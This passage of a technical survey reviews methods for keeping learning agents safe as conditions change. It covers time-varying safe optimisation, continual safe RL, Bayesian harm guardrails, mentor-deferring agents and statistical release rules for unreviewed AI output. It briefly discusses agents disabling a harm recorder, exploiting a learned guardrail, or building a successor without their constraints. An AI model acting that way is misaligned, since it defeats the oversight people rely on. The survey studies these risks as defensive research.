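An accepted candidate also becomes the safe policy for the next round, so the doctor's original prescription does not come back automatically when conditions change. It would have to pass the test as a new candidate. The guarantee compares two policies, so it can hold while both get worse.

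### TVSafeOpt: a set of permitted settings that can shrink

In SafeOpt's theory, a setting that has entered the safe set stays there. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents TVSafeOpt, a version that can remove settings from the set as the machine or its surroundings change.

One change is that the kernel now assigns a lower correlation to measurements taken further apart in time. In one of the paper's experiments, the correlation between measurements of the same setting falls to 0.61 after 15 steps and 0.14 after 30. Suppose a nearly noise-free trial gives a safety margin of 1, the prior standard deviation is 1 and β = 2. The lower bound at the same setting is then 0.30 after five steps and −0.40 after ten. Without another trial, the permission would expire after seven steps. The kernel thus serves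 the same purpose as the earlier discounting of old trials, but within a model that also produces a confidence bound.

TVSafeOpt also uses a time Lipschitz constant L(t), which caps how much the safety margin at any setting can change in the next step. Before combining a new confidence interval with the previous one, it widens the previous one by L(t − 1) on both sides, because the true value may have changed. It can then use a setting's lower bound to certify that setting as safe only if the bound is at least L(t). Certifying a neighbour requires additional margin to cover the distance between the two settings.

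For example, suppose a setting has a lower bound of 0.30, L is 0.05 at every step, and new measurements add nothing. The bound reaches zero at the sixth step, and the setting leaves the safe set unless a permitted neighbour has enough margin to keep it in. Trials nearby can bring it back later. If the whole set becomes empty, the algorithm stops. Stopping is acceptable for a drone that can stay on the ground, but the operator of a gas network would need another fallback.

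If the kernel, the norm limit B and both kinds of Lipschitz constant are right, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the safe set is safe at every step. B was already hard to justify for a machine that doesn't change, and the limits on change over time must now be justified too. Li and colleagues also give a practical version without Lipschitz constants, which permits a setting whenever its current lower bound is at least zero.

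The first experiment with TVSafeOpt used a circle of safe settings that moved back and forth every 50 steps. The search began from a setting that was safe at first but was outside the circle at steps 30 and 170. SafeOpt still counted that setting as safe, while TVSafeOpt dropped it. TVSafeOpt's permitted settings lay inside the true safe region at all three times shown, and its total loss compared with the best safe choice was 77% lower than SafeOpt's. SAFE-BOCP returns to its starting settings after a violation, so its fallback would have been unsafe part of the time.

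The second experiment simulated three gas compressors that shared a changing demand and gradually deteriorated. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 74% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and the total loss was 75% higher. Some unsafe settings remained, whereas a valid bound would almost always have excluded all of them. The result therefore supports the method as a practical improvement but does not support its guarantee.

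### Constraints that agents forget

An agent can lose a constraint without anyone deciding to relax it. Continual reinforcement learning trains one agent on a sequence of tasks, and neural networks often lose earlier skills as they learn new ones. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also forget how to stay safe.

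Two of the simulated robots, a cheetah and an ant, had to run without exceeding a speed limit while the researchers repeatedly removed and restored some of their legs. The third, an arm, had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, without tipping a coffee mug in its way. The safety constraint stayed the same throughout each sequence, but violations rose when the task changed. With CPO, a standard method for learning under constraints, the arm tipped the mug more when it moved on to the button, and again when it later returned to the button.

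The researchers also tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the network parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Their method, Safe EWC, combines EWC with a reward penalty for cost. The table shows the arm's success rate and the average total cost for each robot.

| Method | Arm: success | Arm: cost | Cheetah: cost | Ant: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 89% | 112,210 | 7,368 | 9,181 |
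| Reward only, with EWC | 88% | 130,253 | 6,423 | 11,062 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 | 496 | 886 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 | 393 | 312 |

Protecting old skills with EWC alone raised costs on the arm and the ant, because the network preserved the behavior that had earned reward. Safe EWC avoided the spike in violations, but its arm completed only 14% of its tasks, and an arm that completes few tasks has fewer chances to tip a mug. The arm's costs also varied so much that, for the first three methods, the standard deviation was larger than the average. The comparison is clearer for the cheetah and the ant, where Safe EWC had the lowest costs and earned about as much reward as CPO.

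Of the four methods, only CPO is designed to enforce a cost limit, and it does so only on average. Safe EWC penalises cost but sets no limit on it, and it needs an external signal when the task changes. None of the four computes an upper confidence bound, so none has a mechanism for making the arm more cautious in response to an unfamiliar task.

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) offer a stricter way to preserve a constraint. Their method certifies a region of network parameters around a policy that is safe on an old task. The agent's parameters must stay in that region during all later learning.

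Someone must first specify which actions are unsafe in which states. The method then lists every state with at least one unsafe action and searches for a large box of parameter values within which the policy always prefers a safe action in those states. To prove this for the whole box, it computes the lowest total probability that any policy in the box could give to the safe actions. If a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one, this total must be above 75%. The unsafe action then has less than 25% and at least one safe action has more, so an agent that always takes the most probable action takes a safe one. After each training update, the method moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

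In a grid of ice with holes, agents retrained on a new layout in the ordinary way still had a safe path through the old one in only 10% of runs, compared with 60% for EWC and 100% for SafeAdapt. All three methods learned the new layout perfectly. In a second grid game, where the agent had to avoid poisoned apples, agents trained with each method still followed a safe path in the old task, but only those trained with SafeAdapt chose safe actions in all the dangerous states, including those off that path.

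This is a proof about specified actions, so it needs no confidence level, but it covers only those actions. The method from Anisimov and colleagues protects the old task but not the new one, and it requires a finite list of states. If a hole moves and nobody updates the list, the certificate will still protect the agent only from the hole's old location.

### Limits based on forecasts

A designer could instead let the limits change with the conditions. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, describes two ways safety can fail after a change. The old constraint may no longer fit, or the agent may have the right new constraint but too little time to act on it.

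The paper's method, LILAC+, controls a simulated car merging onto a highway. It forecasts how dense and aggressive the traffic will be and how noisy the sensors will be, then adjusts limits such as the minimum gap to other cars. It also divides the remaining safety budget over the time left. With a remaining budget of 10 and 50 steps to go, each step may use at most 0.2, or less if the forecast is bad. Under strongly changing conditions, a car without constraints had 165.10 violations, one with fixed constraints had 4.76, and one with LILAC+ had 1.55. The reward fell from 119 with fixed constraints to 110 with LILAC+.

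LILAC+ uses only the most likely forecast and makes no allowance for error. It also reads the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which no real car could do. The experiment therefore tests whether adapting the limits helps an agent that knows its current conditions, and provides little evidence about an agent that has to infer them.

A later method, FC-Goal, comes closer to the rule of acting on an upper bound. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), the car infers the traffic conditions from the first moments of each episode and forecasts the conditions in later ones. It draws a region around each new forecast, large enough to have covered a chosen share of its recent forecast errors. The car may take an action only if a low estimate of its future clearance from other cars is acceptable even under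 the worst conditions in that region. If no action meets this test, the car falls back on a cautious one, such as braking in its lane.

The table shows what each part contributed when traffic conditions changed between episodes 30% of the time.

| Version | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
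| Constraint adapted to current conditions | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| Forecast without the calibrated region | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

Forecasting improved only a little on adapting to current conditions, but allowing for forecast errors cut collisions by a factor of ten. This is some of the most direct evidence that the margin for uncertainty matters, though it comes from one simulated task and three random seeds per learning algorithm. The region has no exact guarantee when conditions drift, because past forecast errors may not resemble future ones. The car also checks only a few points on the region's boundary instead of finding the worst case.

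Tomashevskiy reports similar reductions on other road layouts, but the highway figures (11.76% without the safety layer and 0.34% with it) are exactly the averages of the detailed merging results. The summary gives different averages for merging, so at least one row seems to be mislabeled. The evidence for other layouts is uncertain until someone corrects it.

The second kind of failure, acting too late, is the subject of *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026). This method represents traffic conditions as points in a learned space and measures the distance A between the current point and the forecast one. It compares A with C, a distance calibrated from earlier changes after which violations soon fell to an acceptable level. If A is greater than C, the limit on risk tightens to

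τ = τ₀ − λ(A/C − 1).

With a normal limit τ₀ of 0.10, λ = 0.05, A = 3 and C = 2, the new limit is 0.075, so the constraint partly returns before any violation has occurred.

C is a weak measure of what the agent can handle, because it is a percentile taken only over changes the agent recovered from. If the agent recovered from one large change in ten, C would include that recovery but not the nine failures. To get a bound, a designer would have to estimate the probability of recovery for changes of each size, with a margin for the small number of cases.

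In the main test, the method cut the violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after a change from 6.9% to 4.4%. But conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each of these periods contained about 500 further changes. The figure is therefore closer to an overall violation rate than to a measure of recovery, and without the method the rate was almost the same (7.0%) 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change. A version that blocked risky actions but didn't adjust the reward had lower peaks and fewer later violations than the full method. The paper doesn't fully report how well the cars performed their task, so some of the gain may come from driving less usefully.

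The methods differ in what they offer a designer who needs an upper bound:

| Method | What sets the limit | Allowance for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Forecast returns of two policies | Confidence bounds, exact only with unlimited data |
| TVSafeOpt | Gaussian process and caps on change | Confidence bound, if the kernel, norm and caps are right |
| FC-Goal | Forecast traffic conditions | Region calibrated on recent errors, no exact guarantee under drift |
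| LILAC+ | Most likely forecast | None |
| Adjustment speed | Forecast change compared with past recoveries | None on the forecast |
| Safe EWC | Fixed penalty for cost | None |
| SafeAdapt | Fixed list of unsafe actions | Proof for the listed actions only |

### Keeping old constraints until someone disproves them

When the environment changes, a designer can keep the aim and the tolerance fixed while changing a constraint that serves them. A minimum gap between cars, for example, is a means of avoiding collisions, and the gap needed depends on the traffic. Other constraints should stay the same. The researchers defined the cheetah's speed limit to be equally appropriate whether or not the cheetah was missing a leg. This difference between constraints makes two positions in the literature conflict less than they seem to. Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods should explicitly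 retain safety constraints when tasks change, while Tomashevskiy argues that fixed constraints can become unsafe or needlessly strict. Since agents forget constraints and slow drift is hard to notice, it seems prudent to keep each old constraint until evidence shows that it is unnecessary.

In the FC-Goal experiment, the car with a fixed constraint kept the greatest minimum distance and earned the least reward, yet it collided 32 times as often as the car with the full method. The outdated constraint may not explain the whole difference, since the two cars differed in several respects, but keeping a greater minimum distance clearly did not make the car safe.

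Suppose a warehouse robot must stay out of the area around a machine, and someone moves the machine. The old constraint now forces the robot to detour around an empty piece of floor and leaves the machine unprotected. It is reasonable to keep the old area closed until someone has checked it, but dangerous to assume that the old constraint is still sufficient.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) proposes a faster way to update an agent in this situation. Its network learns separately where the agent is likely to go and what each place costs, so the agent has to relearn only the costs when the machine moves. If a planned route includes three steps near the machine's old position and two near its new one, at a cost of 1 per step, the route's cost changes from 3 to 2. The paper reports that the agent adapts within a few interactions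 in a simple maze. However, the method relies on an estimate of the cost, not an upper bound, and the agent may have to enter the new danger area to learn that the cost has changed.

Whether to keep a constraint also depends on what the agent does instead. If the constraint bans a manoeuvre and the robot can safely stand still, keeping the ban for too long wastes time but causes little harm. A constraint that makes the agent follow an old policy can cause more harm, because the old policy has its own risks, which can grow. Suppose a patient's sensitivity to insulin has changed, and the upper bound on the risk of dangerously low blood sugar is now 8% with the doctor's original dose and 6% with a new one. If the tolerance is 5%, the rule rejects the new dose and keeps the patient on the original, which has a worse bound. To avoid this, the designer has to apply the same test to the original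 dose and decide in advance who takes over when neither dose passes.

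## Bounding harm with a posterior over theories of the world

A doctor choosing between two insulin doses may have two explanations of the patient's records, one implying that the higher dose is harmless and the other that it is dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for this kind of uncertainty. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories of how the world works and calculates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm under each theory. If the risk exceeds the tolerance under a cautious but plausible theory, the guardrail blocks the action.

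Suppose one of the theories is correct, but we don't know which. If the guardrail averages the theories' estimates of harm, the average may be too low when the correct theory predicts harm and the others don't. If it uses the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the risk, but one far-fetched theory can block every action. The guardrail therefore also takes each theory's posterior into account.

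### Three theories and one action

Suppose three theories remain after the data have come in.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0180 |

The products add up to 0.023, which is the average risk across the theories. With a tolerance of 0.05, a guardrail that used the average would permit the action. Bengio and colleagues' simplest rule, which we call the product rule, uses the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product. Here that is theory C, so the estimate is 0.9 and the guardrail blocks the action.

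The average is a sound forecast if the posterior is right. But almost all of the risk comes from theory C, and if C is true, the action will nearly always cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the product rule eventually gives an upper bound if the observations are independent and come from the same unchanging source, and the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Under these conditions the true theory's posterior rises towards 1 and at some point overtakes all the others. After that, if the rule selects a different theory, that theory has a lower posterior than the true one but a product at least as large, so its probability of harm must be higher.

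Nobody can tell when that point has been reached. Suppose C is true, but a run of unlucky data has cut its posterior to 0.002 and raised A's to 0.918. B now has the largest product, so the rule gives a risk of 0.05 when the real risk is 0.9. More data would correct the mistake, but the agent may already have acted.

The product rule can also remain too cautious after a lot of data. If theory A has a posterior of 0.9999 and a harm probability of 0.00001, and C has the remaining 0.0001, then C still has the larger product. The guardrail blocks an action whose average risk is about one in 10,000, because the rule sets no minimum posterior for the cautious theory.

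### A bound that holds at every step

An agent's observations usually depend on each other, because earlier results affect what it does next. For this case Bengio and colleagues use a set of plausible theories. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm in the set. In the example, it depends heavily on α:

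| α | Theories kept | Bound on harm | Decision at a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | A | 0.001 | permit |
| 0.05 | A and B | 0.05 | permit |
| 0.01 | A, B and C | 0.9 | refuse |

The theorem requires α to be less than δ times the true theory's prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at every step, so the bound is never too low. With δ = 5% and a prior of 10%, α must be below 0.005. Of the three α values in the table, only 0.01 could give a 95% guarantee, and only if the true theory's prior was above 20%.

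The proof limits how badly the data can mislead the agent. It tracks 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, which starts at 10 if the prior is 10%. As long as the true theory generates the data, this number does not rise on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the number has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so the true theory's posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.5%. Bengio and colleagues compare the number to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price grew twentyfold more than 5% of the time, an investor could buy at the start, sell after the rise and make money on average.

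This guarantee avoids two problems that weakened earlier bounds. It covers every step at once, so it holds however often the agent checks its evidence. It also covers every possible action, so it remains just as reliable when the agent favours actions with low estimated harm.

Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require a set of plausible theories. This bound is the largest product divided by δ times the true theory's prior. With δ = 5% and a prior of 10%, it is 0.018 / 0.005 = 3.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

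### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the guardrails on a problem small enough for exact calculation. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. This bandit had ten arms, each with a known set of up to ten features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent began by giving them all equal prior probability.

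Each episode lasted up to 25 choices, but ended early if a reward above a fixed level made the bandit explode or if the guardrail blocked every arm. The researchers set this level at the best arm's expected reward, so the arms with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes with different values of the tolerance, C.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Harm probability under the true theory (not available in practice) | Almost no deaths at a low tolerance, many at 0.1 |
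| Average over the posterior | No deaths at a low tolerance, frequent deaths at a higher one, generally with less reward than the true theory |
| Product rule | Few deaths and little reward |
| Plausible set, α close to 0 | Few deaths and little reward, even at a higher tolerance |
| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Plausible set, α close to 1 | Few refusals and frequent deaths, with more reward up to a point |

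Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths at a tolerance of 0.1, because the tolerance applied to each choice separately. Twenty-five choices with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the risk for a whole episode below 5% would require a tolerance of about 0.002.

With the plausible set, the guardrail must be very strict for the guarantee to hold. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every arm. At middling values, it did not clearly improve on the average, and the theorem provided no guarantee.

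The test also favoured the average risk, because the researchers drew the hidden list at random from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. This made the average risk exactly calibrated across episodes. A real designer can't arrange this, and the experiment did not test how the guardrails compare when the prior is wrong.

In another 10,000 episodes, the agent chose arms at random with no refusals or deaths, and the researchers compared the plausible-set bound with the true risk. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often overall than the theorem guarantees. This high overall rate came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low, so a designer who checked only the overall rate would have wrongly trusted the bound on those arms.

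### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Ending the episode works poorly for an agent that has to keep working. In an earlier design, described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent instead hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a chosen share of the total. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. In the example above, a share of 95% would keep theories A and B, and 99% would keep all three.

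At each step the agent also draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior. It calculates what the mentor would earn in that world, and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It always defers if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

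The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, heads earns a reward of 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as a warehouse robot opening a fire door for the first time. For any such event, there is a world-model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives no reward afterward. Data from before the event can't distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays constant until then. If the agent keeps models that cover a large enough share of the posterior, this model remains among them, and the worst-case value of causing the event is zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor.

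If s is the share and w is the copy's prior, the probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most

(1 − s) / w.

With w = 0.001, the share has to be 99.995% to keep this probability below 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a long period, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could give the true world much more weight.

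The theorem doesn't require anyone to describe or even recognise the dangerous event, which is an advantage over a guardrail that needs a definition of harm. The event only has to be simple enough for a program in the agent's class of models to detect, and the true rewards must always stay at least slightly above zero. The drawback is that the agent treats all new events alike, so it also avoids being the first to cause a useful one. The theorem also gives no further protection against an event once the mentor has caused it, so a mentor who opens the fire door once, for a good reason, may remove the constraint on the agent opening it.

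### Golden handcuffs

A simpler version replaces the worst-case calculation with one very large possible loss. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L. An agent that has been getting good rewards therefore has little reason to risk a new scheme, since the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, and the agent resumes once that value recovers.

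This makes the average act almost like a threshold on risk. If the agent assigns probability p to a permanent reward of −L, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, the mentor takes over once p reaches 0.2%.

Ebtekar and Cohen criticise the earlier proof for showing only that the agent eventually matches one mentor, with no bound on how long this takes. Their agent competes with the best of several mentors, and in a run of T steps it does noticeably worse than that mentor on only about T^(2/3) steps. A run a thousand times longer has about a hundred times as many such steps. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never causes a simple event before a mentor does.

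The required L depends on the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. Each extra bit doubles L, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times larger. The limit on how often the mentor has to step in for safety grows in proportion to L. With L = 999, a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior of 0.001 on the true world, that limit is already about 690,000 steps. The theorem is therefore most useful for catastrophes with short descriptions, and many of the outcomes people worry about may not have short descriptions.

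Neither agent can run as designed. Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only with very simple models, and no computer can calculate the prior that Ebtekar and Cohen use. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

Other researchers study when an agent should ask for help or do nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks a mentor when its situation is far from those it has asked about before. The paper scores the agent by its probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, not at each step. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but may abstain. If every situation is far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to learn which actions are worthwhile, and its loss per step can't shrink to zero.

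### When the true theory is missing

All these guarantees assume that the true theory has a prior above zero, because no amount of data can raise a probability of zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, in which the coin is biased by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the probability of heads is 70% under the first theory and 30% under the second, an excess of ten heads over tails makes the first about 4,800 times as probable as the second. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten about 78% of the time, so the agent is usually almost certain of a false theory. The favoured theory also keeps changing, however long the tossing goes on.

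If tails means harm and the 70% theory has the most posterior weight, a plausible set with α = 0.001 contains only that theory. The bound on harm is then 30%, although the true risk is 50%. The five critics that agreed on a risk of 2% had the same problem, because an ensemble is a rough posterior that may give the true theory no weight.

With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on whichever theories fit the observations best. This is less reassuring for rare harm, because a theory can predict thousands of ordinary events well and be wrong about a harmful one. A broad prior is more likely to include the true theory, but it also gives each theory a smaller prior probability, so α must be lower and the guardrail refuses more actions.

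### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can calculate a posterior over all theories except in small examples. A co-author of the paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* agrees, in a forum post with the same title, that obtaining the posterior is the hard part. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes to train neural networks to estimate the posterior. He argues that more computing power would bring the estimates closer to it, which would make the guardrail safer as AI systems grow more powerful. However, more computing power can't correct a bad prior or supply missing data.

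Approximation is especially hard for a cautious rule, because the bound may depend on a theory with very little weight. Suppose a program draws 100 theories at random from the posterior. It will miss a theory with a weight of 0.5% about 61% of the time. A 95% chance of including that theory takes about 600 draws, and for a theory with a weight of 0.00005, the bandit's α, it takes about 60,000. An average is easier to estimate, since missing one improbable theory usually changes it only slightly.

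An agent could also learn to exploit a guardrail built from a neural network by proposing harmful actions that the network wrongly rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem but do not solve it.

### Harm and the record of harm

The guardrail also needs data about harm, which must be recorded somehow. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the record shows harm. As long as the recorder works, both make the same predictions, so the data cannot distinguish them. If an agent disables the recorder and then causes harm, the record shows none, and the posterior shifts towards the wrong theory, the one that predicts the record.

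A plausible set can help before this happens. If α is small enough, the set very probably contains both theories until the recorder first fails. If the correct theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt. Averaging over the theories would give the correct one only part of the weight, perhaps too little to block the action.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of records more broadly. It proposes training a predictor on data that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it estimates whether harm will happen rather than whether people will report it. The predictor also acts as a guardrail on its own answers, withholding any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a threshold compared with staying silent.

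This limits the increase in risk, not the total. A rise of 0.69 doubles the odds, which could take the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 10% to 18%. The guardrail also uses a single estimate of the posterior average, with a threshold strict enough to allow for error, rather than the most cautious plausible theory. It depends on silence being the safe choice, and according to the paper, situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

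The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that systematically understates harm. The bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of such predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and the most that training can multiply that share. The argument that both are small is plausible, because understating harm consistently takes many coordinated errors that training never rewards. But the theorem measures safety relative to the posterior, so it does not cover errors in the posterior caused by missing data or a bad prior.

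### Acting on old memories

A simpler use of posterior risk already runs on language-model agents. These agents may store facts for weeks and then act on them, for example by shipping a parcel to a remembered address. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, present AMV-Guard, which tests each action that would change something in the outside world. It lists the remembered facts that the action depends on and estimates the probability that each is wrong, using features such as its age and source. The action must then pass two tests:

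- The expected loss must not exceed either a fixed limit or the cost of declining.
- The probability of a loss above the fixed limit must be low enough.

Suppose an address has a 10% chance of being wrong, declining to ship carries a loss of 1, the loss limit is 0.5, and the permitted probability of a larger loss is 5%. Misdirected leaflets would be a loss of 0.4, so the agent can ship them without checking the address. A parcel worth 4 also has an expected loss of only 0.4, but it fails the second test because there is a 10% chance of losing 4. The agent can confirm the address first. If the check is right 90% of the time, a positive result lowers the chance of error to 1.2%, so the agent can ship the parcel.

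For an item worth 100, even a positive answer would leave an expected loss of 1.2, which is more than the loss from declining, so the agent should decline without running the check. AMV-Guard runs a check only if the answer could change its decision. Sometimes only two checks together could do so. In one comparison, a version that valued each check separately carried out only 17% of the safe actions, while a version that looked two checks ahead carried out 100%. Neither version took any harmful actions.

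Wang and colleagues tested the method in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools such as messaging and Wi-Fi settings, and AppWorld, which simulates a range of apps. AMV-Static uses the same information as AMV-Guard but does not choose its checks based on earlier answers. Each cell shows the share of cases in which a harmful action got through, the share of tasks completed and the average cost of checks.

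| Policy | ToolSandbox | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7%, 68.2%, 0 | 18.9%, 35.5%, 0 |
| Check everything | 23.7%, 74.6%, 1.98 | 6.3%, 11.0%, 5.60 |
| AMV-Static | 0%, 72.3%, 1.84 | 8.4%, 30.5%, 2.66 |
| AMV-Guard | 0%, 73.9%, 1.22 | 7.9%, 28.0%, 2.09 |

On ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard was as safe as the static version with a third less checking. Its measured harm rate of zero comes from 600 test cases, each run three times. Even if the cases were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.5% at 95% confidence. The measured rate also excludes harm from errors in the agent's original plan. With those errors included, 7% of runs caused harm.

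AppWorld was a harder test because the researchers recalibrated AMV-Guard for it without retraining it, and used a simplified version with one combined check. This version let through 16% of the harmful actions the agent proposed. It was also slightly less successful than the static version, so the main gain was again more efficient checking.

AMV-Guard leaves no margin for error in its probability estimates. Calibration reduced the average gap between stated and actual error rates from 32 percentage points to 8, but that is still larger than the 5% limit. If the gate estimates a 4% chance of a wrong address and the true figure is 12%, the parcel goes out unchecked. It would be safer to test an upper bound on that probability.

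The gate can also miss a fact that an action depends on. With unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar kinds of data or loosely worded text, it found 92% to 96% of the critical facts, and harmful actions got through in 8% to 15% of cases. If the gate leaves the address off its list, it treats it as certain, just as a Bayesian agent treats a theory with a prior of zero as impossible.

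## Releasing AI output without human review

AMV-Guard determines before each action whether a check is worth running. A company whose staff review everything an AI system writes can ask more broadly which answers can go out unread. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) propose a statistical test for lifting the constraint that a person checks every output.

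### From full review to a release rule

In the workflows under study, one model, the generator, writes an answer, and another, the verifier, scores it between 0 and 1 and gives feedback. If the score is too low, the generator tries again. A release rule sets the score an answer needs and the number of attempts allowed. The workflow releases the first answer that reaches that score, and hands the task to a human expert if none does.

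A high score alone is weak evidence that an answer is correct. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 checked plans for stacking blocks and accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. Allowing more attempts can raise or lower the error rate among answers that pass. On a set of difficult financial questions with a required score of 0.90, Cho and Sun found errors in 13% of the answers that passed on the first attempt and 25% of those that passed later. With a required score of 1.00, the error rate was 6% with one attempt and 1.5% with up to ten, though only 32 answers passed on the first attempt.

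So the procedure relies on experts' judgments of the answers themselves:

1. The company sets a tolerance d for the error rate among released answers, a permitted failure probability δ, a list of candidate rules and the number of answers that experts will judge.
2. For each pilot task, the procedure picks one of the required scores at random and runs the workflow until an answer reaches it or the attempts run out.
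3. An expert judges each answer that passes. The pilot ends at the planned number of judgments, whatever the experts have found.
4. For each rule, the procedure computes how likely a rule with an error rate of exactly d would be to produce so few errors.
5. It approves the rules for which this probability is low enough, and adopts the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it approves none, people go on reviewing everything.

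Step 4 uses the same binomial formula as the robot's accident count. Suppose experts judge 120 answers and find one error. If the true error rate were 5%, the probability of finding at most one error would be 1.6%. A company could approve the rule if it had chosen it in advance with δ = 10%, but might not be able to if it were testing 30 rules at once.

### Testing many rules at once

Suppose a designer runs a separate test with δ = 5% on each of 100 constraints, all slightly too risky to lift. Each test errs almost 5% of the time, so the designer wrongly lifts about five constraints. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 99%. Step 5 makes this worse, because a lenient rule that passed by luck releases more answers than a stricter rule that passed correctly.

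The simplest correction divides δ by the number of tests, so each of the 100 tests has to pass at 0.05%. With a tolerance of 5%, this raises the number of error-free judgments required from 59 to only 149.

Cho and Sun use a more powerful correction, the weighted Holm procedure. Each rule receives a share of δ before the pilot. The procedure first tests the rule whose evidence is strongest relative to its share. If that rule passes, the procedure divides its share among the remaining rules in proportion to their own shares, which makes the next test slightly easier. The procedure stops at the first failure and approves no more rules. With three equally weighted rules, δ = 5% and probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%, the limits are 1.7%, 2.5% and 5%, so all three pass. A fixed limit of δ/3 for each rule would have approved only the first.

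This is safe because when the procedure first approves a too-risky rule by mistake, all the other too-risky rules are still on the list and their shares have not been reallocated. The limit for the mistaken rule is therefore at most δ times its fraction of the too-risky rules' total weight. These limits add up to δ across all the too-risky rules. With 100 constraints that are all too risky, the chance of wrongly lifting even one is at most 5%. The argument also holds when the tests share data, as they do here because one expert judgment counts for every rule that would have released that answer.

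### Financial questions

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about company reports, with up to ten attempts per question. The share of correct answers rose from 54% on the first attempt to 89% on the tenth, so releasing every answer would have exceeded a 5% tolerance. They tested 30 rules, each combining one of three required scores with one of ten limits on attempts, with δ = 10%. They repeated the pilot 30 times and measured the results on 1,000 other questions. For comparison, they tried simple rules that release an answer after several high scores in a row.

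| Release rule | Expert judgments | Released without review | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
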